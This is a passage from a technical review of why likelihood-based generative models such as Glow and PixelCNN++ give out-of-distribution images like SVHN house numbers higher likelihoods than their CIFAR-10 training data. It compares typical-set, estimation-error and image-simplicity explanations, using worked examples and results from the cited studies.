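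The third premise, about where the anomalous inputs lie, is the conjectural one, although any input with a likelihood far above the average is outside the typical set by definition. Whether SVHN images are outside it depends only on how widely the likelihoods of ordinary images vary, which is measurable. Kamkari and colleagues compared OOD images with the model's own samples instead of its training data. A flow trained on FashionMNIST assigned notably lower likelihoods to its own samples than it assigned to OOD images, so the anomaly isn't merely a mismatch between the training data and what the model generates.

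The definition does not explain why the density is high. The typical-set explanation attributes it to the geometry of high dimensions, which would affect a perfect model as much as a flawed one. The generator that draws a house number once in 10³⁰⁷ attempts also satisfies the first three premises for all practical purposes, but there the high density comes from a mistake. Likelihoods and samples look the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires evidence about the true distribution of photographs, in particular about whether it assigns house numbers any density at all.

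### Early doubts

Choi and colleagues considered typicality in 2018, using the example of a Gaussian in 784 dimensions, and decided that treating it as the sole reason for the anomaly was "premature". Nalisnick and colleagues later said that Choi and colleagues had judged typicality not to be a crucial factor, which is a somewhat stronger claim.

Their main evidence was the success of a method that should have failed if the typical-set explanation were right. They trained five models and scored each input by the mean of its log-likelihood across the models minus the variance, a score called the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC). In a test on simulated Gaussian data, this score was highest at the origin and fell steadily with distance, so it could not detect that the origin is atypical. On real images it nevertheless separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 1.00. Measuring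 each image's distance from the shell in Glow's latent space, which does test a form of typicality, gave an AUROC of only 0.744. If SVHN's likelihood varies greatly between the five models, that suggests error in the individual models rather than a property of the distribution they were all trained on.

This evidence is weaker than it first appeared, because Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce WAIC's performance. Their earlier ensemble of five Glow models had also left the gap nearly unchanged, although it averaged the likelihoods without penalising their variance.

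Choi and colleagues also made a measurement in 2018 that does not depend on WAIC. If Glow had mapped its training distribution, CIFAR-10, exactly onto a standard Gaussian, the latent vectors of CIFAR-10 images would lie close to radius 55.4, where nearly all of the model's own samples lie. They found that the latent vectors of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images all lay at smaller radii, with averages between 42 and 54. This is evidence against the assumption that in-distribution images occupy the model's typical set, at least in latent space, and it shows that the models of the time were measurably imperfect.

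Kamoi and Kobayashi raised a different problem with the recommendation to test typicality. Suppose the training data form two separate clusters and a flow has to generate them from a single Gaussian. An invertible, continuous map cannot split the Gaussian in two, so some density remains between the clusters. In a two-dimensional experiment, Kamoi and Kobayashi found that points in this gap had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, close to the −3.25 of the real data. When the latent distribution also had two peaks, the average for the same points fell to −40.11. OOD inputs of this kind can fall inside the model's typical set, where both one-sided and two-sided likelihood thresholds miss them.

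## The estimation-error explanation

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) ask whether house numbers have a high likelihood under the true distribution that CIFAR-10 came from, or only under the model because it has estimated that distribution wrongly. They read the typical-set explanation as implying that house numbers have high density under the true distribution, and they argue that model error is more plausible.

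Their argument starts from the support of a distribution, the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero density. They think it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution "even given infinite samples". A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would then give every house number zero density and every CIFAR-10 photograph positive density, so Bishop's rule would work unchanged, with an AUROC of 1. A change of coordinates would preserve this separation, because it can reorder inputs with positive density but cannot bring a house number into the support.

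### A small error with a large effect

An estimation error can make house numbers more likely than photographs under a model, even if the model generates plausible photographs and never house numbers. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. Let P be uniform over a million outcomes, so that each has probability 10⁻⁶. A model moves 1% of the probability from these outcomes to 10,000 others that P never produces, spreading it evenly. Each outside outcome then has probability 0.01/10,000 = 10⁻⁶, and each inside outcome has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. Every outside outcome is therefore more probable than any inside one, although 99% of the model's samples are still outcomes that P could produce. The average log-likelihood of data from P falls only from −13.8155 to about −13.8255 nats.

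With fewer outside outcomes, a smaller error is enough:

| Outside outcomes | Mass the model misplaces | Average log-likelihood of data from P (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None (true model) | 0 | −13.8155 |
| 100 | 0.01% | −13.8156 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −13.8165 |
| 10,000 | 1% | −13.8255 |

The outside outcomes in this example are at most 1% more probable than the inside ones, whereas Glow assigns SVHN a higher likelihood by a factor of roughly 10⁹⁹⁴. The example can be scaled up to give a larger ratio. If a model moves a small share ε of the probability mass from m inside outcomes to n outside ones, each outside outcome becomes about εm/n times as probable as each inside one. The possible ratio therefore depends on how many inside outcomes there are for each outside one.

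For images, the ratio may be enormous. Glow uses 3.464 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test images, and a Glow trained on SVHN uses 2.057 for SVHN test images. If these figures are close to the entropies of the two datasets, Shannon's count of typical sequences implies that CIFAR-like images outnumber SVHN-like ones by a factor of about 2⁴³²². An error of ε = 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ is then enough to give house numbers their observed likelihood advantage of about 2³³⁰². The imaginary generator that draws a house number once in 10³⁰⁷ attempts has an error of this size. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate the volumes, but they point out that many more combinations of pixels produce a texture than a smooth surface.

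### Why training does not remove the error

Maximum-likelihood training amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data distribution P to the model P_θ,

KL(P ‖ P_θ) = E_P[log p(x) − log p_θ(x)]

where E_P is the average over data from P. Outside inputs never enter this average. They affect it only because the model's total mass is fixed at 1, so mass that lies outside is missing inside. If a model is correct except that it has moved a share ε of its mass outside the support, the divergence is −log(1 − ε), or about ε nats, wherever that mass has gone. Misplacing 1% costs 0.01 nats per image. For a 32 by 32 colour image this is 0.000005 bits per dimension, far below the differences that papers report. Misplacing 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ costs nothing that a computer could register.

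The opposite mistake increases the divergence much more, and makes it infinite if the model gives zero density to a region where the data have positive probability. Zhang and colleagues argue that, with a finite training set, maximum likelihood therefore favours overdispersed models, which spread their mass more widely than the data do.

Good samples don't rule out the error either, because a leak of one part in 10³⁰⁷ of the probability would never show up in them. A model can therefore generate good images and have an excellent held-out likelihood, yet assign particular images a density that is wrong by a huge factor.

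This shows that training can leave probability mass in the wrong places, but it doesn't explain why that mass would end up on images of house numbers when Glow gives random noise a very low likelihood. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the combination of the network's architecture and the maximum-likelihood objective.

### Pushing the likelihood down

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether existing networks can represent a density without the anomaly. They trained PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST with two objectives, using five random seeds for each. One was the usual objective, and the other rewarded high likelihood on clothing and penalised it on MNIST digits. The AUROC for detecting digits was 0.097 with the usual objective and 1.000 with the penalty. The average log-likelihood of held-out clothing images fell from −1550 to −1562 when the penalty was added.

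If these log-likelihoods are in nats, the log-likelihood of clothing falls by about 0.02 bits per dimension. This drop is small but probably real, since it is roughly twice the standard deviation between seeds. The same architecture can therefore fit clothing almost equally well while giving digits a low likelihood. The negative examples here came from MNIST, unlike the unrelated images that Hendrycks and colleagues used, so the result shows what the network can represent but not how well it would detect other unfamiliar images.

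The experiment is weaker evidence about the true distribution than it may seem, because held-out likelihood does not show which of the two models is right about digits. If digits really had a high density under the FashionMNIST distribution, in a region of negligible mass, removing that density would be a mistake, but the likelihood of held-out clothing would hardly change. It hardly changes when a model adds such a region by mistake, for the same reason.

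### If the supports overlap

Zhang and colleagues also argue that house numbers do not have high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution. If house numbers had positive density there, the supports of the two distributions would overlap. They prove that every detector would then have a non-zero probability of error, even one that uses the exact density of the in-distribution data. They find it implausible that no method could perfectly separate house numbers from photographs of animals and vehicles.

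The theorem is correct, but it sets no lower limit on the error. Two concentric Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions have the same support, but if one has half the variance of the other, the best test confuses them with a probability below 10⁻³⁹. Nobody could distinguish a detector with that error rate from a perfect one, so we can't conclude that the two datasets have disjoint supports just because people and good detectors separate them easily.

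The other consequence is that a wrong model can detect OOD inputs better than the true one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for separating P from a known alternative Q is the ratio of their densities, p(x)/q(x). A model with a density proportional to this ratio differs from P unless q is constant, yet it achieves the highest possible AUROC against Q.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by treating a Glow model already trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution. They drew 40,000 samples from it and trained a smaller Glow on them for only 50 epochs. The smaller model was clearly worse on fresh samples, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the true model. But it was better at detecting CelebA faces, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. Its errors had lowered the likelihood of both the samples and the faces, but the faces' likelihood fell more.

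The experiment used only one pair of distributions, and the true model already detected the faces well, so the result shows that the effect can happen but little about how large it is. Comparisons with CelebA are also fragile. Kamkari and colleagues found that likelihood does not behave as expected when samples from their own CIFAR-10 flow are compared with CelebA. *The Signal in the Noise* cites another detector whose AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the smaller images and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones.

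A wrong model can beat the true one in ordinary settings where the supports overlap, so such a result is no reason to think that the supports are disjoint. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives a one-dimensional example in which the in-distribution data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and the OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The true model, with mean 0, reaches an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes its fit arbitrarily bad but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because the likelihood then decreases steadily from left to right across the data.

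### Zero density or very low density

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of disjoint supports is "untestable". For example, if the procedure behind CIFAR-10 let through one house number in every ten billion images, perhaps through a labelling mistake, the chance of finding even one among the dataset's 60,000 images would be about 6 in a million. The dataset would almost certainly be unchanged.

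The supports would overlap, however, and a perfect model would have to give house numbers a high likelihood. If the stray images resembled those in SVHN, that model would need at most 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN on average, plus 33 bits per image because the mistake is rare. The total is about 2.07 bits per dimension, compared with 2.389 under Glow, so house numbers would be more likely under the true distribution than under Glow. They would also be more likely than CIFAR-10 photographs, unless the entropy of the photographs is below 2.07 bits per dimension.

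The intuition that nobody would ever draw a house number from CIFAR-10 is sound for any number of draws people could make. It is much less reliable for judging whether the probability is zero, 10⁻³⁰⁷ or 10⁻¹⁰, and the sign of the likelihood gap under a perfect model can depend on which it is. One could insist that stray house numbers are contamination and not part of the CIFAR-10 distribution. That makes the supports disjoint by definition, but the claim is then about what should count as CIFAR-10 rather than how the images came to be there.

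Many generative models cannot give any image zero density. A flow with a Gaussian latent distribution has positive density at every point, and autoregressive image models normally give every pixel value some probability. If the true support is limited, such a model will be wrong outside it, however well it is trained. The fact that a model gives house numbers some density is therefore uninformative. The amount of density still needs an explanation, and the retrained PixelCNN++ shows that it can be far lower.

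### Replies from the other side

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, replied that even a perfect model could show the anomaly. The average log-likelihood of data from Q under a model P_θ is

E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − H(Q)

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q. The same identity holds with P in place of Q. If the model is perfect, P_θ equals P, and the average advantage of the OOD data is H(P) − H(Q) − KL(Q ‖ P). OOD data therefore score higher whenever their entropy is lower by more than the divergence. In the example of concentric Gaussians with half the variance, the entropies differ by 1,065 nats and the divergence is 297, which leaves the 768 nats calculated earlier.

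This reply assumes that P and Q have the same support, which Zhang and colleagues deny. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that if the supports were disjoint, the divergence would be infinite, and a perfect model would give OOD data an average log-likelihood of minus infinity. Since nobody observes this, they write that model fit "may indeed be part of the issue". They could have conceded less, because a flow cannot produce a log-likelihood of minus infinity, and its finite values would look much the same whether its error outside the support was tiny or large.

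Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the cause of high OOD likelihoods, because they consider it inconsistent with their finding that models assign lower likelihoods to their own samples than to OOD images. They do agree that CIFAR-10 and SVHN images almost certainly do not overlap, and that the anomalous inputs lie in regions of high density and very low mass.

The finite example answers this objection. In it, 99% of the model's samples are inside outcomes, which each have probability 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ and so score below the outside outcomes, which each have probability 10⁻⁶. The kind of error Zhang and colleagues describe would therefore produce what Kamkari and colleagues found. Kamkari and colleagues themselves expect the true density of house numbers to be close to zero, and describe the model as departing from the truth in a region of small volume. Their denial that the model fits badly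 overall is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' claim, which is only that the model is badly wrong in a small region.

The same measurements also provide some of the best evidence of misfit. A perfect model would give its own samples and held-out data the same distribution of likelihoods. Kamkari and colleagues instead found a "stark difference", with generated samples almost always having lower likelihoods than in-distribution images. This was also true of models trained on MNIST, which rank the OOD datasets correctly. If a model's samples are less likely on average than the data, its entropy is higher than its average negative log-likelihood on the data, as one would expect if maximum likelihood makes models overdispersed.

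A third reply is that the dispute rests on a misreading. When Nalisnick and colleagues proposed typicality in 2019, they blamed a mismatch between "the model's typical set and its areas of high probability density". That claim is about the model, so it can be true whether or not the distribution of real photographs has any density near images of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues note this in a footnote, adding that the 2019 paper does not mention estimation error and that later authors took its claim to be about the data.

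The 2019 method also blurs the distinction. Nalisnick and colleagues tried estimating the model's entropy from its own samples, but detection was markedly better when they used the average negative log-likelihood of the training data instead. For a perfect model, the two estimates would agree, apart from sampling noise and overfitting. Their test in effect checks whether an input's likelihood resembles that of real training images, which makes sense even for a flawed model.

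Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of such tests to estimation error. If a model wrongly gives some OOD images very high likelihoods, those values will be further from the training average than the likelihoods of ordinary test images, and a two-sided test will catch them. The success of a typicality test is therefore compatible with both accounts. If the typical-set explanation is read as a claim about the model, it describes where the anomalous inputs lie, and estimation error is one possible reason why the density there is high. The two accounts still conflict over a perfect model, whose likelihood Zhang and colleagues expect to detect images of house numbers without a second threshold.

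### Tests on newer models

The anomaly has hardly changed since 2018, although generation has improved greatly. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Glow's AUROC was 0.075 in 2018. In 2024, Kamkari and colleagues got 0.063 with a flow and 0.064 with a diffusion model. *The Signal in the Noise* reports 0.105 for a model trained by flow matching, a recent method that learns a velocity field that carries noise to images.

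*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tests the connection between fit and detection more directly. Among RealNVP flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, those with a better likelihood on faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. The paper also fits a mixture of Gaussians to the internal features of an image classifier, with one component for each ImageNet class. Moving the covariances towards the identity matrix made the fit worse but steadily improved detection. A 2025 review in *Machine Learning* also states that even perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good anomaly detection.

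These findings count against the simple idea that any gain in likelihood will improve detection. They are less damaging to Zhang and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that the relevant errors barely affect held-out likelihood. But if a model's samples and likelihoods can both improve without reducing these errors, it is hard to say what improvement in a model would test the explanation.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added Gaussian noise to SVHN images before computing their likelihoods with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. The AUROC rose quickly towards 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. They use Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's decomposition to explain this, because noise raises the entropy of the OOD data. But the SVHN images are out-of-distribution with or without noise. The result shows that Glow's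 high density is confined to a thin layer around clean images, and an estimation error in a small volume would have that shape too.

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, looked for the counterintuitive behavior in 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 features, and found that it was rare. A flow's likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.86, the highest of the 14 methods. Their definition is strict because it counts a failure only if many other detectors do clearly better on the same data. One dataset with an AUROC below 0.5 did not count because most of the other detectors also failed on it.

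Kim and colleagues attribute the rarity to lower dimension and weaker correlation between features. The role of dimension fits the finite example. Suppose that the OOD inputs occupy a region half as wide as the in-distribution region in every dimension. To make the smaller region denser, a model has to misplace about a millionth of its probability mass in 20 dimensions, but only about 10⁻⁹²⁵ of it in 3,072 dimensions. However, the Gaussian shell also depends on high dimension, so the typical-set explanation predicts the same pattern.

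*The Signal in the Noise* gives more specific evidence of error. When the flow-matching model maps images back to noise, large patches of constant background remain visible instead of becoming Gaussian noise. This happens with CIFAR-10 images as well as with SVHN, so the model is measurably wrong about some of its in-distribution data. The paper suggests that the network's U-Net architecture may be the cause. In the same experiments, the images with the highest likelihoods were simple ones with constant backgrounds.

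They also trained an ensemble of five models from different random starting points to repeat Choi and colleagues' WAIC method. If each model had made its own random errors on SVHN's house numbers, the five likelihoods should have varied more for those images than for CIFAR-10 images. The variances overlapped heavily, and WAIC reached an AUROC of only 0.332. If estimation error causes the anomaly, the five models must have made much the same error.

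## The simplicity explanation

Images of house numbers have flatter backgrounds and less texture than the photographs in CIFAR-10, and handwritten digits are plainer than pictures of clothing in the same way. In both pairs, a model trained on the more complex images gives higher likelihood to the plainer ones, and the anomaly disappears when the datasets are swapped. According to the simplicity explanation, models give high density to inputs that are smooth, compressible or of low intrinsic dimension, even if those inputs look nothing like the training data.

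### Entropy and the direction of the anomaly

The entropy identity of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem gives the shortest account of this one-way pattern. For a model P with density p and OOD inputs from Q with density q, it comes from adding and subtracting log q inside the average:

E_Q[log p(x)] = E_Q[log q(x)] − E_Q[log q(x) − log p(x)] = −H(Q) − KL(Q ‖ P)

Training can change the divergence but not the entropy, which depends only on the OOD inputs.

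Suppose there are perfect models of both P and Q. Under the model of P, inputs from Q have an average advantage of H(P) − H(Q) − KL(Q ‖ P). Under the model of Q, inputs from P have an average advantage of H(Q) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ Q). The entropies cancel in the sum of the two advantages, leaving −KL(Q ‖ P) − KL(P ‖ Q). This sum is never positive, so at most one of the advantages can be positive. With perfect models, the anomaly can therefore occur in only one direction, and only in favour of the dataset with the lower entropy.

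The published Glow results allow a rough estimate of the two terms. No model can average fewer bits than the entropy of the data. Glow trained on SVHN averages 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN, so the entropy of SVHN is at most 2.057, and its divergence from the CIFAR-10 model is at least 0.332. If Glow's figures for the datasets it was trained on are close to their entropies, CIFAR-10 has about 1.4 bits per dimension more entropy than SVHN, which is over four times the divergence. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem left measuring the two terms to future work because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

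Even if OOD images have higher log-likelihoods on average, they may not have the higher value in most pairs. In a later version of their paper, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore add a bound based on Chebyshev's inequality. If μ is the average advantage of the OOD inputs, and σ² is the sum of the variances of the two sets of log-likelihoods, a random OOD input has a higher likelihood than a random in-distribution one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². For the concentric Gaussians with half the variance, μ is 768 nats and σ² is 1,536 + 384 = 1,920, so the probability is at least 99.7%. The bound is uninformative when log-likelihoods vary so much within a dataset that σ exceeds μ.

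Kim and Yoon built on the identity in February 2026. In their experiment with noisy SVHN images, likelihood began to rank the datasets correctly once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Their theorem explains why. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ turns Q into Q′, then

H(Q′) ≥ (d/2) log(e^(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²)

At σ = 0.01, or 2.56 of the 256 pixel levels, the bound is about 3.5 bits per dimension if SVHN has an entropy near 2.057. Glow encodes CIFAR-10 test images at 3.464 bits per dimension. The bound therefore predicts the reversal at almost exactly the noise level where Kim and Yoon saw it, provided their Glow fits CIFAR-10 about as well as the 2018 model.

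But the bound applies to every model, good or bad, because no density can encode noise in fewer bits on average than the noise's entropy. The experiment therefore confirms that entropy can control the ranking, but it cannot show whether Glow assigns accurate likelihoods to clean images of house numbers.

Kim and Yoon also turned the idea into a detector. It uses the internal features of a pretrained image classifier to score how closely an image resembles the training data, adds more noise the weaker the resemblance, and then computes the likelihood of the noisy image. With ResFlow, another normalizing flow, trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.026 to 0.992. The AUROC was 0.994 when the flow received only the noise and no image, and 0.995 when the resemblance score was used without a flow, so the detector's performance probably comes mostly from the classifier's features.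 Kim and Yoon do not claim that their detector beats the resemblance score alone.

### Compressed size

Entropy is a property of a distribution, so it cannot measure the complexity of a single image. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues measured each image's complexity by the size of its losslessly compressed file, in bits per dimension. No algorithm can compute an image's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, but the compressed size is an upper bound.

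Glow and PixelCNN++ were trained on CIFAR-10 and evaluated on twelve datasets. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by three greyscale datasets with large black backgrounds, then SVHN, then CIFAR-10 itself. Faces, traffic signs and a reduced version of ImageNet had lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10, and random noise had by far the lowest.

In a more controlled test, they simplified the noise images by averaging pixel values over blocks 2, 4, 8, 16 and finally 32 pixels wide, then enlarging the result to the original size. Likelihood rose with each increase in block size. But averaging also lowers contrast, since the mean of k × k independent values has 1/k² of the variance of a single value. With the largest blocks, the images are nearly uniform grey, so this test alone cannot separate the effect of smoothness from that of low variance.

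Serrà and colleagues drew the colour of each single-colour image uniformly at random, so any given pixel takes the same values with the same frequencies as in the noise images. The two datasets therefore have identical variance at every pixel and differ only in how pixels relate to one another, yet they lie at opposite ends of the likelihood ranking. The variance argument cannot explain this ranking if it treats pixels as uncorrelated, though a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix could.

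Across all the images, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, depending on the model and the compressor (PNG, JPEG2000 or FLIF). It was between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. Images of a single colour or pure noise widen the range and so probably strengthen the correlation. Later work found a similar relationship with PNG size in diffusion models.

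Serrà and colleagues then corrected for complexity by subtracting the compressed size L(x) from the negative log-likelihood:

S(x) = −(1/d) log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high score S marks an input x as OOD. An image scores high if a generic compressor encodes it better than the trained model does, whether the image is simple or complex. If we treat the compressor as a model that gives x a probability of 2^(−file size), S is a likelihood ratio between a general-purpose model and the trained one. S is also a computable relative of randomness deficiency from algorithmic information theory.

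With FLIF as the compressor, the results for models trained on CIFAR-10 were:

| OOD dataset | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Reduced ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
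| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The last row should be 0.5, since those images are not OOD. Serrà and colleagues compared every dataset with the images the model had trained on, so part of Glow's 0.736 on CIFAR-100 reflects the difference between seen and unseen images. The corrected score also depends on the compressor. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, it reached 0.997 with FLIF but 0.493 with JPEG2000.

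### Backgrounds and likelihood ratios

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined which parts of an input produce the high likelihood. They trained PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST and found that the share of black pixels in an image correlated at 0.85 with its log-likelihood. Per-pixel likelihood maps showed that the background dominated the total for both clothing and digits. A thin digit leaves more background than a coat does, and a pixel surrounded by black is easy to predict.

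Ren and colleagues found a related problem in DNA. A recurrent network, trained on sequences of 250 letters from ten classes of bacteria, had to detect sequences from 60 classes that biologists discovered later. Its likelihoods reached an AUROC of only 0.626, because they depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence. This proportion varies from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria and is a poor guide to which kind of bacterium a sequence comes from. Ren and colleagues' term "background statistics" includes this proportion, so it is a somewhat broader idea than simplicity in the sense of file size.

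Ren and colleagues trained a second model, the background model, on corrupted data. They replaced letters or pixels at random, usually 10–20% of them, which destroys specific patterns but leaves the overall statistics roughly intact. The score is log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p₀ is the background model's density. If an input consists of independent background and meaningful parts, and both models predict the background equally well, the background terms cancel. The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits, from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.626 to 0.755 for bacteria. They chose the amount of corruption using other OOD data, such as greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images.

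Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain the success of such ratios with the entropy identity. If R is the reference model, with density r, the entropy of the OOD inputs cancels:

E_Q[log p(x) − log r(x)] = KL(Q ‖ R) − KL(Q ‖ P)

The same holds for the in-distribution data. If the trained model fits its own data well, the ratio ranks the datasets correctly on average as long as the reference fits the OOD inputs at least as well as it fits the in-distribution data. The ranking can fail if the reference fits the OOD inputs much worse. The ratio therefore doesn't depend on entropy, but it does depend on the choice of reference. Later tests on other models and datasets gave mixed results.

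### Local correlations in flows

High likelihood for plain images requires the model to predict their pixels well without having seen such images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced how flows manage this. Many flows, including RealNVP and Glow, consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the input unchanged and uses it to transform the rest:

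y = (x + t) · exp(s)

Here x is the part of the input that the layer changes, and a network computes the shift t and the scale s from the rest. The layer adds the sum of the s values to the log-likelihood, so training pushes them up. But a large s also magnifies x + t, which moves the latent vector away from the origin and lowers its density. A large s therefore raises the likelihood only where x + t is close to zero, that is, where −t accurately predicts the hidden pixels x.

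RealNVP often hides pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. Neighbouring pixels in natural images usually have similar colours, and copying from neighbours works on almost any picture. Kirichenko and colleagues inspected the layers of a small RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST and found that it predicted hidden pixels as well in MNIST digits as in clothing. The layers' scales were largest in areas of one colour. The outlines of the digits were still visible in the latent vectors, which should look like noise.

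A flow can also pass information between its layers. When Kirichenko and colleagues hid the top or bottom half of an image, the first layer predicted the missing half badly, but the second and third reconstructed it almost perfectly, even for digits. The flow had been trained only on clothing, so it could not have inferred half a digit from the other half. The earlier layers must have stored information about one half in the pixels of the other, where later layers could use it.

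Much of this evidence is visual, but two experimental changes support it. Giving the prediction networks a narrow bottleneck, which limits how much they can copy, improved the separation of clothing from digits. Training the flow on high-level image features instead of pixels also improved it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem report that Schirrmeister and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that low-level features dominate the likelihoods of convolutional models. To address this, Schirrmeister and colleagues used a likelihood ratio whose reference model was trained on 80 million small images of all kinds.

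The estimation-error explanation leaves open what determines where a model's misplaced mass goes, since the training objective does not depend on it. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the architecture determines this, and that flows are biased toward solutions that raise the likelihood of most structured images at once. This would explain why misplaced mass lands on house numbers and not on random noise, and why five separately trained models with the same architecture make much the same error.

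The architecture of flows can't be the whole cause, though, because autoregressive models have the same problem. So did the Gaussian that Wang and colleagues fitted to raw pixels, which used no neural network. Kim and colleagues also found the problem in a RealNVP without convolutions, which had no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. It seems more likely that local correlation is the strongest regularity in photographs, and that any model trained on them learns it, even if its architecture doesn't make that easy.

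Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, tested the link between image simplicity and likelihood in five flows trained on CIFAR-10: Glow, its constant-volume version, ResFlow and two others. They used the pooled noise images of Serrà and colleagues and also altered CIFAR-10 images, blurring some into blocks and adding noise to others. In all ten combinations of flow and image set, simpler images had latent vectors closer to the origin, where the density is highest. In the three flows whose volume term varies from image to image, that term was also larger for simpler images. Both parts of the likelihood were therefore higher for simpler images, which explains why removing the volume term in 2018 did not remove the anomaly.

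They also found SVHN images close to radius 55.4 in latent space, on the same shell as CIFAR-10 images. A test of distance from the shell had an AUROC of 0.479 on this pair, no better than guessing. Choi and colleagues had reported 0.744 in 2018, with both datasets inside the shell, so the result depends on the particular flow. Osada and colleagues suggest that a flow would naturally map SVHN far outside the shell, that simplicity pulls it inwards, and that the two effects happen to cancel. Even simpler images, such as heavily pooled noise, end up well inside the shell, and the test detects them. The inward pull is well supported, but where SVHN would otherwise lie is conjecture, because nobody can observe SVHN without its simplicity.

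They summarise the pull towards the origin in an inequality, (ε²/L²)(1 − P(B)) ≤ C₁e^(C(x)). They derived it from their experiments and, for data with a diagonal Gaussian distribution, analytically. C(x) is the image's complexity, C₁ is a constant, L limits how much the flow stretches distances near x, and P(B) is the probability of a ball of radius ε around the latent vector. They interpret the inequality to mean that low complexity forces P(B) up and so draws the vector towards the origin. But if P(B) is the ball's probability under the latent Gaussian, it is almost zero for any small ball in 3,072 dimensions, wherever the ball lies. The factor 1 − P(B) is then practically 1 and the inequality constrains only L, so the measurements are better evidence for the pull than the formula is.

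### Intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues describe simplicity geometrically. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and researchers often assume that these images lie near curved surfaces, or manifolds, of much lower dimension. The local intrinsic dimension of a point is the dimension of the manifold that contains it. For example, a point on a circle in the plane has two coordinates but a local intrinsic dimension of 1, because it can move only along the circle. An image's local intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways the image can change slightly and remain plausible.

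A model can concentrate its density tightly around a manifold of low dimension without giving it much mass. Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture of two distant Gaussians in three dimensions. The main component has weight 1 − δ and standard deviations σ, σ and ε, so if ε is tiny it is a thin sheet with an intrinsic dimension of 2. The outlying component has weight δ and standard deviations ε, σ and ε, which makes it a thin thread with an intrinsic dimension of 1. A Gaussian's peak density is its weight divided by (2π)^(3/2) times the product of its standard deviations. With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, this gives:

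| | Main component | Outlying component |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 2 | 1 |
| Probability mass | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Product of standard deviations | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Peak density | about 634 | about 6,350 |

The outlying mode is ten times denser than the main one, yet only one sample in a thousand comes from its component. If ε shrinks to 10⁻⁶, the outlying mode becomes a thousand times denser than the main one, but its mass does not change. In general, the outlying mode is denser when ε is less than about σδ.

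The same reasoning explains why the anomaly occurs for OOD inputs of lower intrinsic dimension than the training data. Only these inputs can have both high density and negligible mass. Inputs of higher dimension would fill a larger volume, so a high density there would add up to a large mass and the model would generate them, which it does not. The entropy account has the same structure, with entropy as the logarithm of the volume.

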